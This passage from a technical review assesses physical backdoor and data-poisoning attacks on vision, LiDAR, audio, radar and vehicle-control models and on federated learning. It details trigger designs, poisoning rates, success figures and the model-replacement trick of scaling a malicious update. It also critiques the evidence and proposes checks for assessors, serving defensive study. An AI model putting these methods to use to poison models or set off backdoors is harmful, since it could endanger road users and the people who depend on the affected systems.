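where T is a random change of size, viewing angle, rotation, brightness or noise, and E is the average over such changes. To make this sum small, the model has to give the target label to all the altered versions, which favours features of the trigger that the changes leave intact. Average success in the complex scenes rose to between 78% and 82%. A square on the chin instead of the forehead improved from 10% to 75%.

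Each of these rates is an average over five target labels, with 20 photographs per setting, so a single photograph changes the result for one target by five percentage points. The paper gives no measured distances or angles for the complex scenes. An assessor can conclude that varied training makes a large difference, but not whether the trigger would work at the distance of a particular door camera.

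PTB needs an attacker who controls training, since the images change in every pass through the data. Someone who can only poison data could perhaps imitate it by storing several altered copies of each image. The operator's own software could also make a backdoor more robust, because developers commonly rotate and shift training images at random to make a model more accurate. Wenger and colleagues applied such changes to both clean and poisoned images.

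### People at a distance

An object detector draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. The same pedestrian may fill half the image or cover a few dozen pixels, so distance matters much more than in face recognition. A backdoor can make the detector mislabel an object or miss it.

Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, tried to make a detector overlook anyone with a certain picture on their clothes. In the training images, they scaled the picture to the size of each person, because both look smaller from farther away. On edited photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, this variable-size trigger succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 31% to 50% for pictures of a fixed size in pixels. The researchers also tried rotation, brightness and similar changes borrowed from attacks on classifiers, which succeeded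 only 17% to 24% of the time. But they applied each change separately, so the result does not show that PTB's combination would fail on a detector.

They then trained the detector further on images they had altered to make the trigger as hard as possible to recognise, and tested it in three settings. On edited photographs, it succeeded 81% of the time. In computer-generated scenes with a figure in a printed T-shirt, it succeeded 100% of the time at 2 metres, 83% at 7 metres and 79% at 12 metres. The success rate fell to 29% when the figure turned 60 degrees away from the camera. Such scenes let researchers change one condition at a time, but they only simulate real conditions.

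Finally, the researchers printed a real T-shirt and filmed nine videos in a corridor and on a roof, in sun and rain. The detector missed the wearer in 36% to 78% of cases across the videos, averaging about 60%. A detector without a backdoor missed the wearer in at most 5% of cases. The attack's success rate was therefore about 20 percentage points lower with a real shirt than with edited photographs, even after training meant to prevent this drop. Qian and colleagues observed that the attack worked better close up and from the front, but they reported no measured distances for the videos.

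The umbrella trigger in *CIS-BA*, an arrangement of two objects in which a person holds an umbrella overhead, shows almost no such loss. The researchers found 1,779 photographs of this arrangement among 118,287 in COCO. They either changed the person's label to "stop sign" or deleted it, without editing any images. They then filmed real people with umbrellas at distances of 1 to 17 metres, through a full turn, and in light ranging from a backlit corridor to strong sun. The success rate was between 95.7% and 100% in each of the six videos that tested these conditions.

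The researchers attribute the result to geometry, because an umbrella stays above its owner whatever the light or angle. The umbrella's size and the variety of the 1,779 real photographs may also have helped, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The test is also small for one with 17,100 video frames, because they amount to less than five minutes at 60 frames per second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The videos that tested substitutions used two people and two umbrellas. For the version in which the person disappears, the researchers should have run a detector without a backdoor on the same videos as a control, because an umbrella can hide part of a person from any detector, though the "stop sign" version hardly needs that control.

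This attack requires only control of the labels, so a dishonest labelling company could carry it out. The detectors lost at most 0.9 points of average precision, the usual measure of accuracy for detectors, and a reviewer would probably overlook such a small drop. But the backdoor should be easier to find than one triggered by a rare sticker. If umbrellas are as common in COCO's 5,000 validation images as in the training images, about 75 validation images show the trigger with the correct label. A reviewer who sorted the errors by scene would see that the detector had labelled pedestrians under umbrellas as stop signs.

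Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trigger works anywhere in the image in *DETOUR*. When the trigger had always appeared in the top left corner during training, its success rate averaged 94% in that corner but only 21% across the whole image. They then photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into COCO images at varying sizes and positions. The average success rate across the whole image rose to 91%.

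The rates Liu and colleagues report come from edited images, although they call the attack practical. A pasted mug casts no shadow on the table, and no hand covers its handle. The attacker also controls all of the training and poisons 30% to 70% of the images. These conditions fit a supplier of ready-made models better than a client in a federation. Many federations start from such a model, which could contain a backdoor before the first round, so an assessor should ask where it came from.

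### Traffic cones and lane markings

A lane detector outputs the positions of lane boundaries, so an attack on it has no target label in the usual sense. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained models to detect a bend in the wrong direction when two traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, were in a certain position beside the lane. Cones look normal on a road, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the traffic datasets they inspected.

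They edited the cones into at most 100 of 3,626 training images and redrew the lane boundaries to match. They then measured the angle between the lane's true direction and the direction the model predicted. On 50 test images with edited cones, four types of backdoored detector were wrong by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on average, compared with 0.8 to 3.1 degrees for detectors without a backdoor. A car that followed a 20-degree error for 20 metres would end up about 7 metres to the side, or roughly two lanes over.

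The researchers also placed real cones in front of two vehicles, in a car park and on a road. One vehicle steered left where the lane turned right, and it hit the roadside trees. This shows that real cones can set off a backdoor planted with edited ones and that the error can affect the steering. The paper presents these tests in pictures and videos without success rates, so it does not show how often the cones failed to set off the backdoor.

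A second version of the attack hides the cones from anyone who inspects the training data. Detectors usually shrink images before processing them, and Han and colleagues made images that look clean at full size but show the cones and a different road once shrunk. The labels match the full-size image, so an inspector sees nothing wrong. Inspectors should therefore look at images as the model receives them.

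Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, replaced the cones with a shapeless trigger that mud on the road or the lens can imitate, so that the attack would still work as the view from a moving car changes. In tests with edited images and physical triggers, its success rate averaged about 25 percentage points higher than other attacks. Such a broad trigger should also activate by accident more often, which gives the owner of a dirty car a chance to discover the backdoor.

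### Accidental triggers

Wenger and colleagues measured how often similar objects set off a backdoor by photographing the volunteers with 26 ordinary accessories, such as hats, masks, scarves and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. They activated the sunglasses backdoor only 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

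The reason was that three of the ten volunteers wore glasses in their clean photographs, so the model learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target label. After the researchers removed these three people from the data and retrained the model, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time.

In a federation, honest clients would supply many such photographs. Pictures of people in ordinary glasses would make a sunglasses backdoor more selective and so harder to discover by accident. Correctly labelled pictures of the trigger sunglasses being worn would weaken the backdoor, like the correctly labelled stop signs with stickers described earlier. A common object is therefore a worse trigger in a federation than experiments on ten volunteers suggest, unless the attacker supplies enough poisoned examples to outweigh the honest ones.

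A defender can also use accidental triggers. Before releasing a face recognition model, the operator could test it on people in a wide range of hats, scarves and glasses without knowing what the trigger is. If the errors are concentrated on one label, and an earlier trusted model does not make them, the operator should inspect the new model further. Selective triggers will escape this test. For example, the umbrella detectors in *CIS-BA* reacted, on average, to only 0.5% to 3.9% of the frames in which the umbrella was in the wrong position, and in the video with the most errors, the errors were mostly borderline cases.

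### Conditions to check for a given camera

An assessor can compare a suspected trigger object, or one from a published attack, with the camera and model in use on six points.

1. Size in pixels: an object of width W at distance d covers about f · W / d pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a sticky note 7.6 centimetres wide covers 15 pixels at 5 metres and 4 pixels at 20 metres. If the software shrinks the image from 1,280 to 320 pixels across, the note at 5 metres is also down to 4 pixels. In a preliminary test by Liu and colleagues, a detector that had learned a trigger 50 pixels wide responded less than 10% of the time when the trigger was 10 pixels wide.

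2. Position: the object has to appear where the model is sensitive to it and where the software does not cut it off. A face recognition system that crops tightly may remove an earring before the model sees it. For a fixed camera, the assessor can mark which parts of the scene a stranger could reach.

3. Occlusion: folds in a shirt, a turned shoulder or another pedestrian can cover part of the trigger. None of the success rates above isolates this effect, so it needs its own test. An umbrella is visible from all sides, whereas a print on the chest disappears when its wearer turns around.

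4. Lighting: strong light can wash out a printed pattern. In the computer-generated scenes of Qian and colleagues, success fell from 96% in medium light to 58% in the brightest. Tests should cover the hours at which the system operates, including night if the camera has an infrared mode, in which colours that differ by day may look alike.

5. Camera processing: blur, compression and resizing affect small triggers most. Moderate motion blur hardly affected the trigger of Qian and colleagues in edited images, but heavy blur reduced its success from 81% to 34%. Results from sharp still photographs may not carry over to a moving vehicle. The assessor should record test images after all processing, at the point where they enter the model.

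6. Chance occurrence: even a rare object turns up often in a large deployment. If each of the 100,000 vehicles in the invented fleet met a given arrangement of cones by accident once a year, the fleet would meet it about 270 times a day. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden needs something much rarer, and an operator who records unexplained errors with their images has a fair chance of noticing anything more common.

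## Light, sound, radio and false sensor readings as triggers

Light, sound and radio triggers are harder to notice than objects such as a bandana or a traffic cone, and an attacker can switch them on for only a moment. They also make it easy to confuse a backdoor with an attack on the sensor. The two need different remedies, because retraining can remove a backdoor from a model but does not repair a sensor.

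### Three attacks that look alike

A laser spot on a stop sign can act as a trigger that makes a vehicle misread the sign. The camera works properly and records the spot as part of the scene. The attack requires a model poisoned to give the target label when the spot appears, because a clean model will usually ignore a small spot.

If the laser shines into the lens instead, the camera records glare that is not on the sign. Interfering with the sensor this way can mislead any model, but a poisoned model may also have learned the glare as a trigger.

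Malware inside the camera could also alter the image whenever it detects a certain pattern of flashes. The laser only switches the malware on. The model itself can be free of backdoors, so a search of the training data or the client updates would find nothing.

### Ink and laser light on road signs

A camera records all the light that reaches it, so a light trigger has to stand out against daylight. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses fluorescent ink that is transparent in ordinary light and glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. An attacker could paint the ink on a sign days in advance and turn on the lamp only when the target vehicle arrives.

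The researchers edited green shapes onto 5% of the training images and changed the labels. The attack then succeeded on an average of about 97% of edited test images in each of three road-sign collections, from Germany, Belgium and China. With 1% of the training images poisoned, one of the networks gave the target label to 91% of the triggered German signs, 73% of the Chinese and only 9% of the Belgian. The 100 compromised vehicles in the hypothetical fleet could poison only about 0.1% of the training data if they held average amounts of it.

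The physical test used a real sign with ink on it, mounted on a tripod on a closed road. The distance varied from 1 to 4 metres and the angle up to 25 degrees to either side. At night, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time at up to 3 metres, and 50% to 100% of the time at 4 metres, depending on the angle. By day, it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time at 1 and 2 metres. There are no daytime rates for 3 and 4 metres because the pattern was not clearly visible.

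Those empty daytime cells should count as failures of the trigger, which would put the daytime average over the four distances between 45% and 50%. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests few trials per setting. Wu and colleagues blame the daytime failures on the lamp, whose light spreads out with distance until it is too weak to make the ink glow in daylight. They do not report separate distances for the lamp and the camera, so the test does not show how well the trigger works when the lamp is close to the sign and the car is far away.

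They also write that the trigger leaves no physical traces, but the ink stays on the sign, and a maintenance crew with an ultraviolet lamp could find it.

A laser spot leaves nothing on the sign and works from much further away. In *LASERGUIDER*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) digitally added red, green or blue spots to 806 of 16,130 training images of Chinese road signs. They then tested the attack on city streets. One person shone a laser pointer at a sign from more than 30 metres away while another took photographs with a phone from 5 to 30 metres away, producing 676 photographs. The attack succeeded on 90.5% of those with red spots, 93.2% with green and 95.3% with blue. A clean model gave none of the photographs the target label. The backdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

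The attack would probably succeed less often than this on new photographs. The first attempt succeeded less than 40% of the time. The researchers then searched for the edited spots that gave the best results, scoring each candidate on the same photographs they used for the final rates. The spots also worked on three other types of network, between 71% and 99.5% of the time, but those tests used the same photographs again, so they don't show how well the spots work on new ones.

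Xu and colleagues also cropped each photograph so that the sign was complete and centred, whereas a real vehicle has to find the sign while moving. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour takes 1.8 seconds to go from 30 metres to 5 metres from the sign, and the attacker has to keep the spot on the sign throughout. Some attempts failed because the spot was too bright or too dim. An overexposed blue spot sometimes looked like the arrow on another sign, and the model gave that sign's label instead of the target label.

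When the researchers tried to filter out the spots by erasing everything that matched their colour and shape, the attack still succeeded more than 48% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary signs fell by 14%. Comparing the vehicle's classifications over several frames might work better, since a real stop sign does not change into another sign when a coloured dot appears.

### LiDAR and poisoning without false labels

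LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection becomes a point with a position and a brightness, and together the points form a three-dimensional scan called a point cloud. A trigger can be any object that adds a recognisable group of points.

In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) planted a LiDAR backdoor using clean-label poisoning, which leaves all labels unchanged. Every poisoned example x′ⱼ in the attack loss given earlier, Σⱼ ℓ(θ; x′ⱼ, yₜ), therefore truly belongs to the target class yₜ. Most attackers instead use examples from other classes, such as stop signs labelled "speed limit". Parsons and Li added their trigger to cars already labelled "car", hoping the detector would learn to treat the trigger as evidence of a car and so classify a pedestrian carrying it as a car too.

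The detector can learn the labels from the cars alone, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Parsons and Li therefore designed the trigger using a stand-in detector that they had trained on public data. They moved the trigger's points around until the stand-in reported a car wherever the trigger was. Points arranged this way are strong evidence of a car, so the victim's detector is more likely to learn to use them during training.

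With the trigger in 16 of 3,260 training scans (0.5%), the detector labelled 63% of triggered pedestrians and 83% of triggered cyclists as cars, an average of 73%. When the researchers replaced the shaped trigger with a ball of randomly placed points, the average fell to 42%. Nearly all of the pedestrians and cyclists went unrecognised with either trigger, but the random ball more often made them disappear without the detector reporting a car in their place.

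The comparison does not show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. Parsons and Li designed the trigger to look like a car to an unpoisoned stand-in model, so it might also work as an adversarial example against a detector with no backdoor. Testing a detector trained on clean data on the same triggered scans would have settled this. The random ball cannot replace that control because the researchers also poisoned the training data with it.

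The attack also did worse on a second type of detector, where it needed a poisoning rate of 10%. At the same confidence threshold, the shaped trigger produced false cars less often than the random ball (47.5% against 56.5%). At a stricter threshold, it produced them more often (25.5% against 8%).

Parsons and Li added the trigger's points to recorded point clouds but did not build a physical version, and they call its use as a practical physical attack an open question. A real object may not behave the same way. The points start out as a ball with a radius of one metre, which is larger than most pedestrians, and the attack was much weaker when the radius was 0.9 metres or less. A solid object of that size would also block laser pulses from reaching whatever is behind it, which the added points don't do. However, Parsons and Li write that another group's earlier LiDAR backdoor, which needed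 false labels, carried over to physical objects.

Clean-label poisoning is still a concern in a federation of vehicles because it relies on correct labels, which honest clients supply. Those same labels weaken an ordinary backdoor. The attacker could put the trigger on parked cars without compromising any client. But at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, one scan in 200 across the fleet must show the trigger, which a few parked cars could hardly achieve. Nobody has shown how low the rate could go in a dataset of that size before the attack fails.

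### Malware inside the sensor

LiDAR attacks without a backdoor are older than backdoor attacks on LiDAR and are better supported by physical evidence. Attackers can blind the sensor with strong light or send it false reflections. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, an attacker sending false reflections must aim and time them precisely throughout the attack, which is difficult when the target is moving.

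That study avoided this difficulty by putting malware into the sensor. The malware was developed in a closed test environment with technical support from the sensor's vendor. It stays inactive until a handheld lamp sends a coded signal. It can then add false objects to the point cloud or delete real ones before the data reach the vehicle's computer.

The lamp activated the malware from up to 300 feet (about 90 metres) away, and when the vehicle drove past at 35 miles per hour. Indoors, the signal worked after reflecting off walls and ceilings. The researchers then tested the attack on a real autonomous vehicle with unmodified production software, causing an emergency stop, an abandoned mission and a collision with an obstacle that the malware had deleted from the scan. The vehicle's cameras were working normally but did not prevent the collision.

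This study provides the strongest physical evidence of harm from any attack in this section, but the perception model had no backdoor. No defence that inspects client updates could have helped, and it would be wrong to cite the study as proof that physical backdoors work on real vehicles.

The attacker needs access to the sensor's software at some point, for example at a supplier, through an update or during maintenance. A digital signature on the software does not help if the attacker adds the malware before the maker signs it. The researchers recommend that sensors prove to another computer, while running, which code they are executing. The malware could also poison a federation's shared model, because a client with an infected sensor would train on the altered scans, but the researchers did not test this.

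### Voices, noises and ultrasound

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into a series of numbers, from which speech software usually computes the frequencies present at each moment. Sounds add together in the air, so an attacker can play a trigger while someone else is speaking.

*FlowMur* (2023), a study of voice commands, includes the most realistic test of a sound trigger. Six people sat in front of a laptop and said each command ten times, then ten more times while a phone a metre away played the trigger. The model recognized over 90% of the commands without the trigger. With the trigger, the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for every speaker. The test used live voices, but it took place in a laboratory with the phone always at the same distance.

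*MASTERKEY* (2023) attacks speaker verification, in which a system decides whether a voice belongs to an enrolled user. The researchers played a trigger through a loudspeaker, recorded it with a phone at several short distances, and submitted the recordings to four poisoned models, with 310 enrolled people as targets. In most tests, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. They did not test long distances, partly because a victim would notice a sound loud enough to carry that far.

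Larger speech models also appear vulnerable. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, researchers played 204 speech clips through a loudspeaker one metre from a microphone. When the clips included the trigger, the model's transcripts had a word error rate of at least 80%. The result was similar when a second loudspeaker on the opposite side played the trigger. Word error rate measures how inaccurate a transcript is, not whether an attacker could make the model write a chosen sentence, so it is not comparable with an attack success rate.

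An attacker could use ultrasound to play a trigger that nobody hears. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) reached a 100% success rate by poisoning less than 1% of the training data. They also set off the backdoor in an Android app by playing the sound over the air. Whether this works depends on how the device records. Digital audio can hold frequencies only up to half the number of samples per second, so a speech system that takes 16,000 samples per second keeps nothing above 8,000 hertz. Ultrasound begins at about 20,000 hertz. Filtering out high frequencies can also make ultrasonic triggers harmless, according to *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024), a study of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper.

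Ultrasound can get past such a filter because microphones distort sound slightly, which can turn a suitable ultrasonic signal into one at audible frequencies before the device digitises it. The survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) describes attacks that deliver hidden voice commands this way, one of them from up to about 175 centimetres. Longer ranges need a large ultrasonic loudspeaker. These attacks disturb the sensor and work on models without a backdoor. An assessor should therefore test the complete device with ultrasound as well as checking the software's filter.

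Attackers can also use environmental noises as triggers. *Hidden in Plain Sound* does this and notes that such a backdoor could go off by chance. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), voice activity detection, which discards audio without speech, weakens that attack because the noises are unrelated to speech. That paper's own backdoor responds to a particular speaker's voice, which voice activity detection would presumably let through.

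Phones in Google's "Hey Google" federation would not store most background noises on their own, but they would be more likely to store a trigger played over the spoken phrase. The teacher model would probably still label that recording correctly, so an attacker who cannot change the labels would need a clean-label method.

### Radio waves and movement

A millimetre-wave radar sends out radio signals and compares them with their echoes to calculate the distance and speed of objects. Wi-Fi sensing measures how people and objects change a signal between two devices. A reflective object or a transmitter can alter the data in both cases.

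Researchers have deceived radar with both physical objects and transmitters. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes objects made of metal foil and stickers, 0.3 to 1 metre in size, that can hide a target from a vehicle's sensors. Many attacks with transmitters required exact knowledge of the radar's settings. A newer system, MadRadar, estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time and can then add, remove or move objects in its data.

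These attacks work without a poisoned model. They show that an attacker's object or signal can register on the sensor in a federation such as NVIDIA's, which trains a radar model to predict obstacles. They do not show that a model could learn that object or signal as a trigger without losing accuracy, or that the backdoor would survive averaging clients' updates. Walls and furniture also shape Wi-Fi signals, so for Wi-Fi sensing an assessor should also check whether a claimed trigger still works after someone moves the furniture.

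Phones and watches measure movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes. A physical trigger for a model that recognises activities could be a particular gesture, and sound can disturb some motion sensors directly. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) trained a second model to slightly alter the readings after the sensor took them and before the device sent them to an online service. The service's classifier then gave the attacker's chosen answer for 91% of the samples in a dataset on recognising people by their walk, and for 97% and 98% in two datasets on everyday activities. They did not test gestures or sound as triggers.

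Chathoth and Lee's method produces adversarial examples, not a backdoor as defined here, despite the paper's title. They trained the classifiers on clean data and planted nothing in them. The attacker needs software on the device that can change every reading. Two backdoor defences failed to stop the attack: one looks for unusual groups of examples inside the model, and the other removes parts of the network. These failures are not evidence against backdoor defences, because the classifiers contained no backdoor to find or remove.

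### Driving manoeuvres as triggers

The triggers described so far change what a perception model recognises. A backdoor can also be in the controller, which decides how hard to brake or steer. In *Stop-and-Go* (2020), a study of systems that reduce traffic jams, the triggers were sensor values such as a vehicle's speed. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (2023) considers an attacker who brakes hard in front of an automated car. The resulting combination of speeds and distance triggers the backdoor, and the car accelerates and crashes into the attacker, who can then claim on insurance.

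Both studies concern neural networks. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, showed that much simpler controllers can have backdoors too. One of their targets was the PID controller, which is common in cruise control and industrial machinery. It calculates its action u from the error e, such as the difference between the actual and the desired distance to the car ahead:

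u = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of past errors) + K₃ · (rate of change of e)

Engineers can choose the controller's parameters K₁, K₂ and K₃ by fitting them to recorded drives. The attacker makes small changes to some of these recordings, for instance by tampering with the data loggers in test vehicles. The fitted controller then works normally, except that it amplifies errors that oscillate at one particular frequency.

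Engineers describe this behaviour by the gain G(ω), the factor by which the controlled vehicle multiplies a regular variation of frequency ω. The attacker tries to maximise the largest gain over all frequencies while keeping the vehicle stable in ordinary driving. Suppose the measured gap varies by 2 metres, and a clean controller halves this variation while the poisoned one multiplies it by eight at the attacker's frequency. The variation grows to 16 metres, which is enough for a crash if the cars are 15 metres apart.

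The trigger in the cruise control experiment was a car that repeatedly sped up and slowed down. A second car copied these movements, and the victim's car crashed into it from behind. In the CARLA driving simulator, the strongest manoeuvres caused a crash every time. When the attacker's acceleration stayed at or below 3 metres per second squared, the crash rate was 33% for the PID controller and 78% for another common type of controller. Cars with clean controllers never crashed.

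For lane keeping, the attacker placed patches on the road to make the car's measured position in the lane swing from side to side. The car with the poisoned PID controller crossed the line by 62% of its width, which is a distance, not a success rate. The clean car did not cross because the researchers had chosen a disturbance that would bring it only as far as the line.

Burbano and colleagues also ran experiments with small robot vehicles, but the crash and lane figures come from the simulator. They tuned the controllers centrally, so the results do not show whether a few clients could plant such a backdoor in a federation.

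A PID controller is easier to check for a backdoor than a large neural network because it has only three parameters. An engineer with a good model of the vehicle can calculate its gain at every frequency and look for an unexplained peak. Burbano and colleagues propose limiting the largest gain during tuning. With this defence, poisoned data no longer led to crashes in their simulations. Random testing is much weaker, since an automated search for dangerous situations found only one crash in 30 trials.

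### Comparing the sensors

The table compares what each attack would require from an attacker and how well researchers have tested it in the real world. None of the tests used a running federated system.

| Sensor and attack | Access needed | Range tested | Traces left | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, fluorescent ink (Wu and colleagues) | Training data and labels; ink on the sign and a lamp | 2 m by day, 4 m at night | Ink on the sign | Moderate: real sign, short distances |
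| Camera, laser spot (Xu and colleagues) | Training data and labels; a clear view of the sign | Camera at 5–30 m, laser beyond 30 m | None on the sign; a spot in stored images | Moderate: many real photographs, also used to tune the attack |
| LiDAR, clean-label trigger (Parsons and Li) | Training scans, but not labels | None | A large object, if anyone built it | None: points added to recorded scans |
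| LiDAR, malware (*Anywhere, Any-Stymie*) | The sensor's software; no poisoned model | About 90 m | Altered software | Strong, but not a backdoor in a model |
| Microphone, sound during speech (*FlowMur*) | Training data; a loudspeaker nearby | 1 m | Sound in any stored recording | Fairly strong: live speakers in one room |
| Radar, false echoes or reflective objects (*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*) | A transmitter or an object; no poisoned model | Differs between attacks | The object, or nothing after a transmission | Real deception of radar, but not a backdoor |
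| Motion sensor, altered readings (Chathoth and Lee) | Software on the device; no poisoned model | Not applicable | Software on the device | None: readings changed in software |
| Controller, driving manoeuvre (Burbano and colleagues) | Tuning data; a car ahead | Following distances of 15–20 m, simulated | Unusual driving in the vehicle's records | Limited: main results from a simulator |

Stored sensor data can help an operator find the cause of a suspicious error. As with a suspicious sticker, the operator should first run the data through a clean model, such as a version from before the suspect clients joined. If that model makes the same error, the cause is probably an adversarial object or a sensor problem rather than a backdoor.

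The operator should compare the suspicious data with data from a second sensor at the scene, preferably from another maker. If only one sensor recorded the suspicious feature, something has disturbed or compromised that sensor. Jamming affects a sensor only while the signal lasts, but malware can keep affecting it after a brief activation. If the sensors disagree and the older model still answers correctly, the disturbance may be a backdoor trigger, and the operator has to deal with both the sensor and the model.

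## How a backdoor on a few clients enters the shared model

Almost all the attacks described so far planted their backdoor in a model trained on one pooled dataset. In a federation, the server averages a malicious client's update with those of honest clients, which weakens the backdoor before it reaches anyone else. How much of the backdoor survives depends largely on how many clients take part in the round and on whether the honest clients' data contain the trigger.

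### Dilution by averaging

If all clients' updates are weighted equally, one malicious vehicle in a round of the invented fleet contributes a thousandth of the average. Two malicious hospitals in a federation of eight contribute a quarter, which is 250 times as much.

Suppose the backdoor needs a parameter to rise from 2.00 to 2.40 and honest training leaves it unchanged. In one round, the two hospitals move it to 2.10, while the vehicle moves it to 2.0004. If every round closed the same fraction of the remaining gap, the parameter would be halfway to 2.40 within three rounds among the hospitals, but only after about 690 rounds among the vehicles.

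The poisoning rate shrinks in the same way. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the rate is the fraction of clients that are malicious times the fraction of those clients' data that is poisoned. If 30% of each malicious client's data is poisoned, the rate is 0.1% × 30% = 0.03% in the fleet and 25% × 30% = 7.5% among the hospitals.

The lowest rate at which any of the camera or LiDAR attacks described above worked was 0.5%, about 17 times the fleet's rate of 0.03%. But rates from small datasets are a poor guide to large ones. If every vehicle held 1,000 images, 0.03% of the fleet's data would be 30,000 images, and Xue and colleagues needed 50.

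In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) compared attacks by one malicious client with attacks by four, and in some tests by 14. They simulated federations of 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and every malicious client used the same small pattern of bars edited into images. The larger group had a higher attack success rate in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average.

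Earlier papers attributed much of this gain to splitting the trigger so that each malicious client trains on only one piece. When the split and whole triggers were tuned equally and used with the same number of attackers, splitting changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Reviewers who read that a "distributed" backdoor is unusually strong should therefore first check how many malicious clients it used.

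### A false temperature reading in aircraft engines

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution directly, with a false sensor reading as the trigger. The study simulated four operators jointly training a model that predicts how many operating cycles an engine has left and raises an alarm when 30 or fewer remain. Each operator held data on 50 engines from a NASA simulator.

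One operator was malicious and poisoned 30% of its examples. In these, the temperature behind the high-pressure compressor dropped far below normal in the last recorded cycle, and the engine was labeled healthy. The attack succeeded when the model raised no alarm for an engine close to failure.

With ordinary averaging, the attack success rate was 94.9 ± 7.9% (mean and standard deviation over five runs). The model's typical error in predicting remaining life was 16.9 ± 0.4 cycles, compared with 16.6 ± 0.8 without an attack, so an operator checking only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

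Mitra and colleagues then divided the same engines among six operators, one of them malicious. The attacker's share of the average fell from a quarter to about a sixth, the poisoning rate fell from about 7.5% to 5%, and the success rate fell to 45.8 ± 25.6%. The wide spread means that the attack did well in some runs and badly in others. One small federation can therefore be much safer than another of nearly the same size, or may only appear so by chance. Among four operators whose engines flew under six different operating conditions, the attack succeeded 99.9 ± 0.3% of the time despite the dilution.

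Krum, the aggregation rule that favours updates close to the others, reduced the success rate with four operators from 94.9% to 6.4 ± 10.0%. This result also serves as a rough control. The cold reading seldom silenced the alarm when Krum kept the malicious updates out, so the reading alone does not explain the 94.9%. However, the attacker in these tests did not try to evade Krum, which Mitra and colleagues call the most important caveat on their results.

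The trigger, a low temperature reading, imitates a sensor fault, but the researchers inserted it into simulated data and did not check it against readings from real engines. An airline's software might discard such a reading as faulty before it reached the model.

### Model replacement

Averaging protects the shared model only if a malicious client cannot enlarge its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated an attack they call model replacement, in which a client tries to replace the global model w with its own model X. In a round of m equally weighted clients, the malicious client multiplies its change, X − w, by m before sending it, and the server's division by m cancels the multiplication. Late in training, the honest clients' changes are small and partly offset one another, so the next global model is close to X.

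In the fleet example, an attacker who wants to raise the parameter by 0.40 would have a vehicle report a change of 400. Clipping on the server removes this amplification, so the attacker's update again counts for only a thousandth of the average. The attacker must also control the client's software, since poisoning the data alone cannot multiply the update. Without clipping, a single round with one of the ten vehicles that such an attacker might realistically control could be enough.

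Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack with semantic triggers on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They divided the training photographs among 100 simulated clients and selected ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green (30 photographs in the collection), had racing stripes (21) or stood in front of a vertically striped wall (12). These features were already in the photographs, which the researchers edited only by adding noise.

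After a single malicious update, the backdoor's success rate rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on other images stayed the same. Data poisoning alone failed to plant a backdoor in one round. When malicious clients could take part repeatedly, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and used data poisoning.

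The gap was wider in a text prediction task with about 80,000 clients, where eight malicious clients were enough for a success rate of 50%. The paper is inconsistent about how many clients an attacker who only poisons data would need, giving 400 in one place and 2.5% of the clients, or about 2,000, in another. By either number, an attacker who controls the update needs far fewer clients.

The car results are weaker evidence about physical triggers than they appear. For each trigger, the researchers kept back three photographs and tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. A rate near 100% is therefore based on only three cars, in images where a sticker would be a pixel or two. An assessor cannot tell from this rate how the backdoor would respond to a green car at another angle or in the rain.

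### Why rare inputs are easier to poison

Of the three car backdoors, the one triggered by a striped wall lasted longer than the one triggered by green paint. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest clients' photographs, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in an attack. Its "edge-case" backdoor targets rare inputs that the model would normally classify correctly. Formally, every targeted input x has a probability P(x) ≤ p in the ordinary data, for some small p above zero. The researchers exclude inputs with zero probability because a defender can more easily recognise inputs entirely unlike the training data.

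In the main image test, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many planes but none in that airline's colours, so no honest client had data that corrected the label. Another test used pictures of people in traditional Cretan costume. Such pictures are rare in a photograph collection, but anyone can wear the costume, which makes it a plausible physical trigger. The tests used photographs and text in simulated federations.

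A short calculation based on their theory shows why unusual inputs suit the attacker. Let x be the numbers that one layer of the network receives for a triggered input, and x′ the numbers it receives for an ordinary one. The attacker must change the layer's weights by some matrix D so that the output for x changes by a chosen amount c and the output for x′ does not change:

D · x = c and D · x′ = 0

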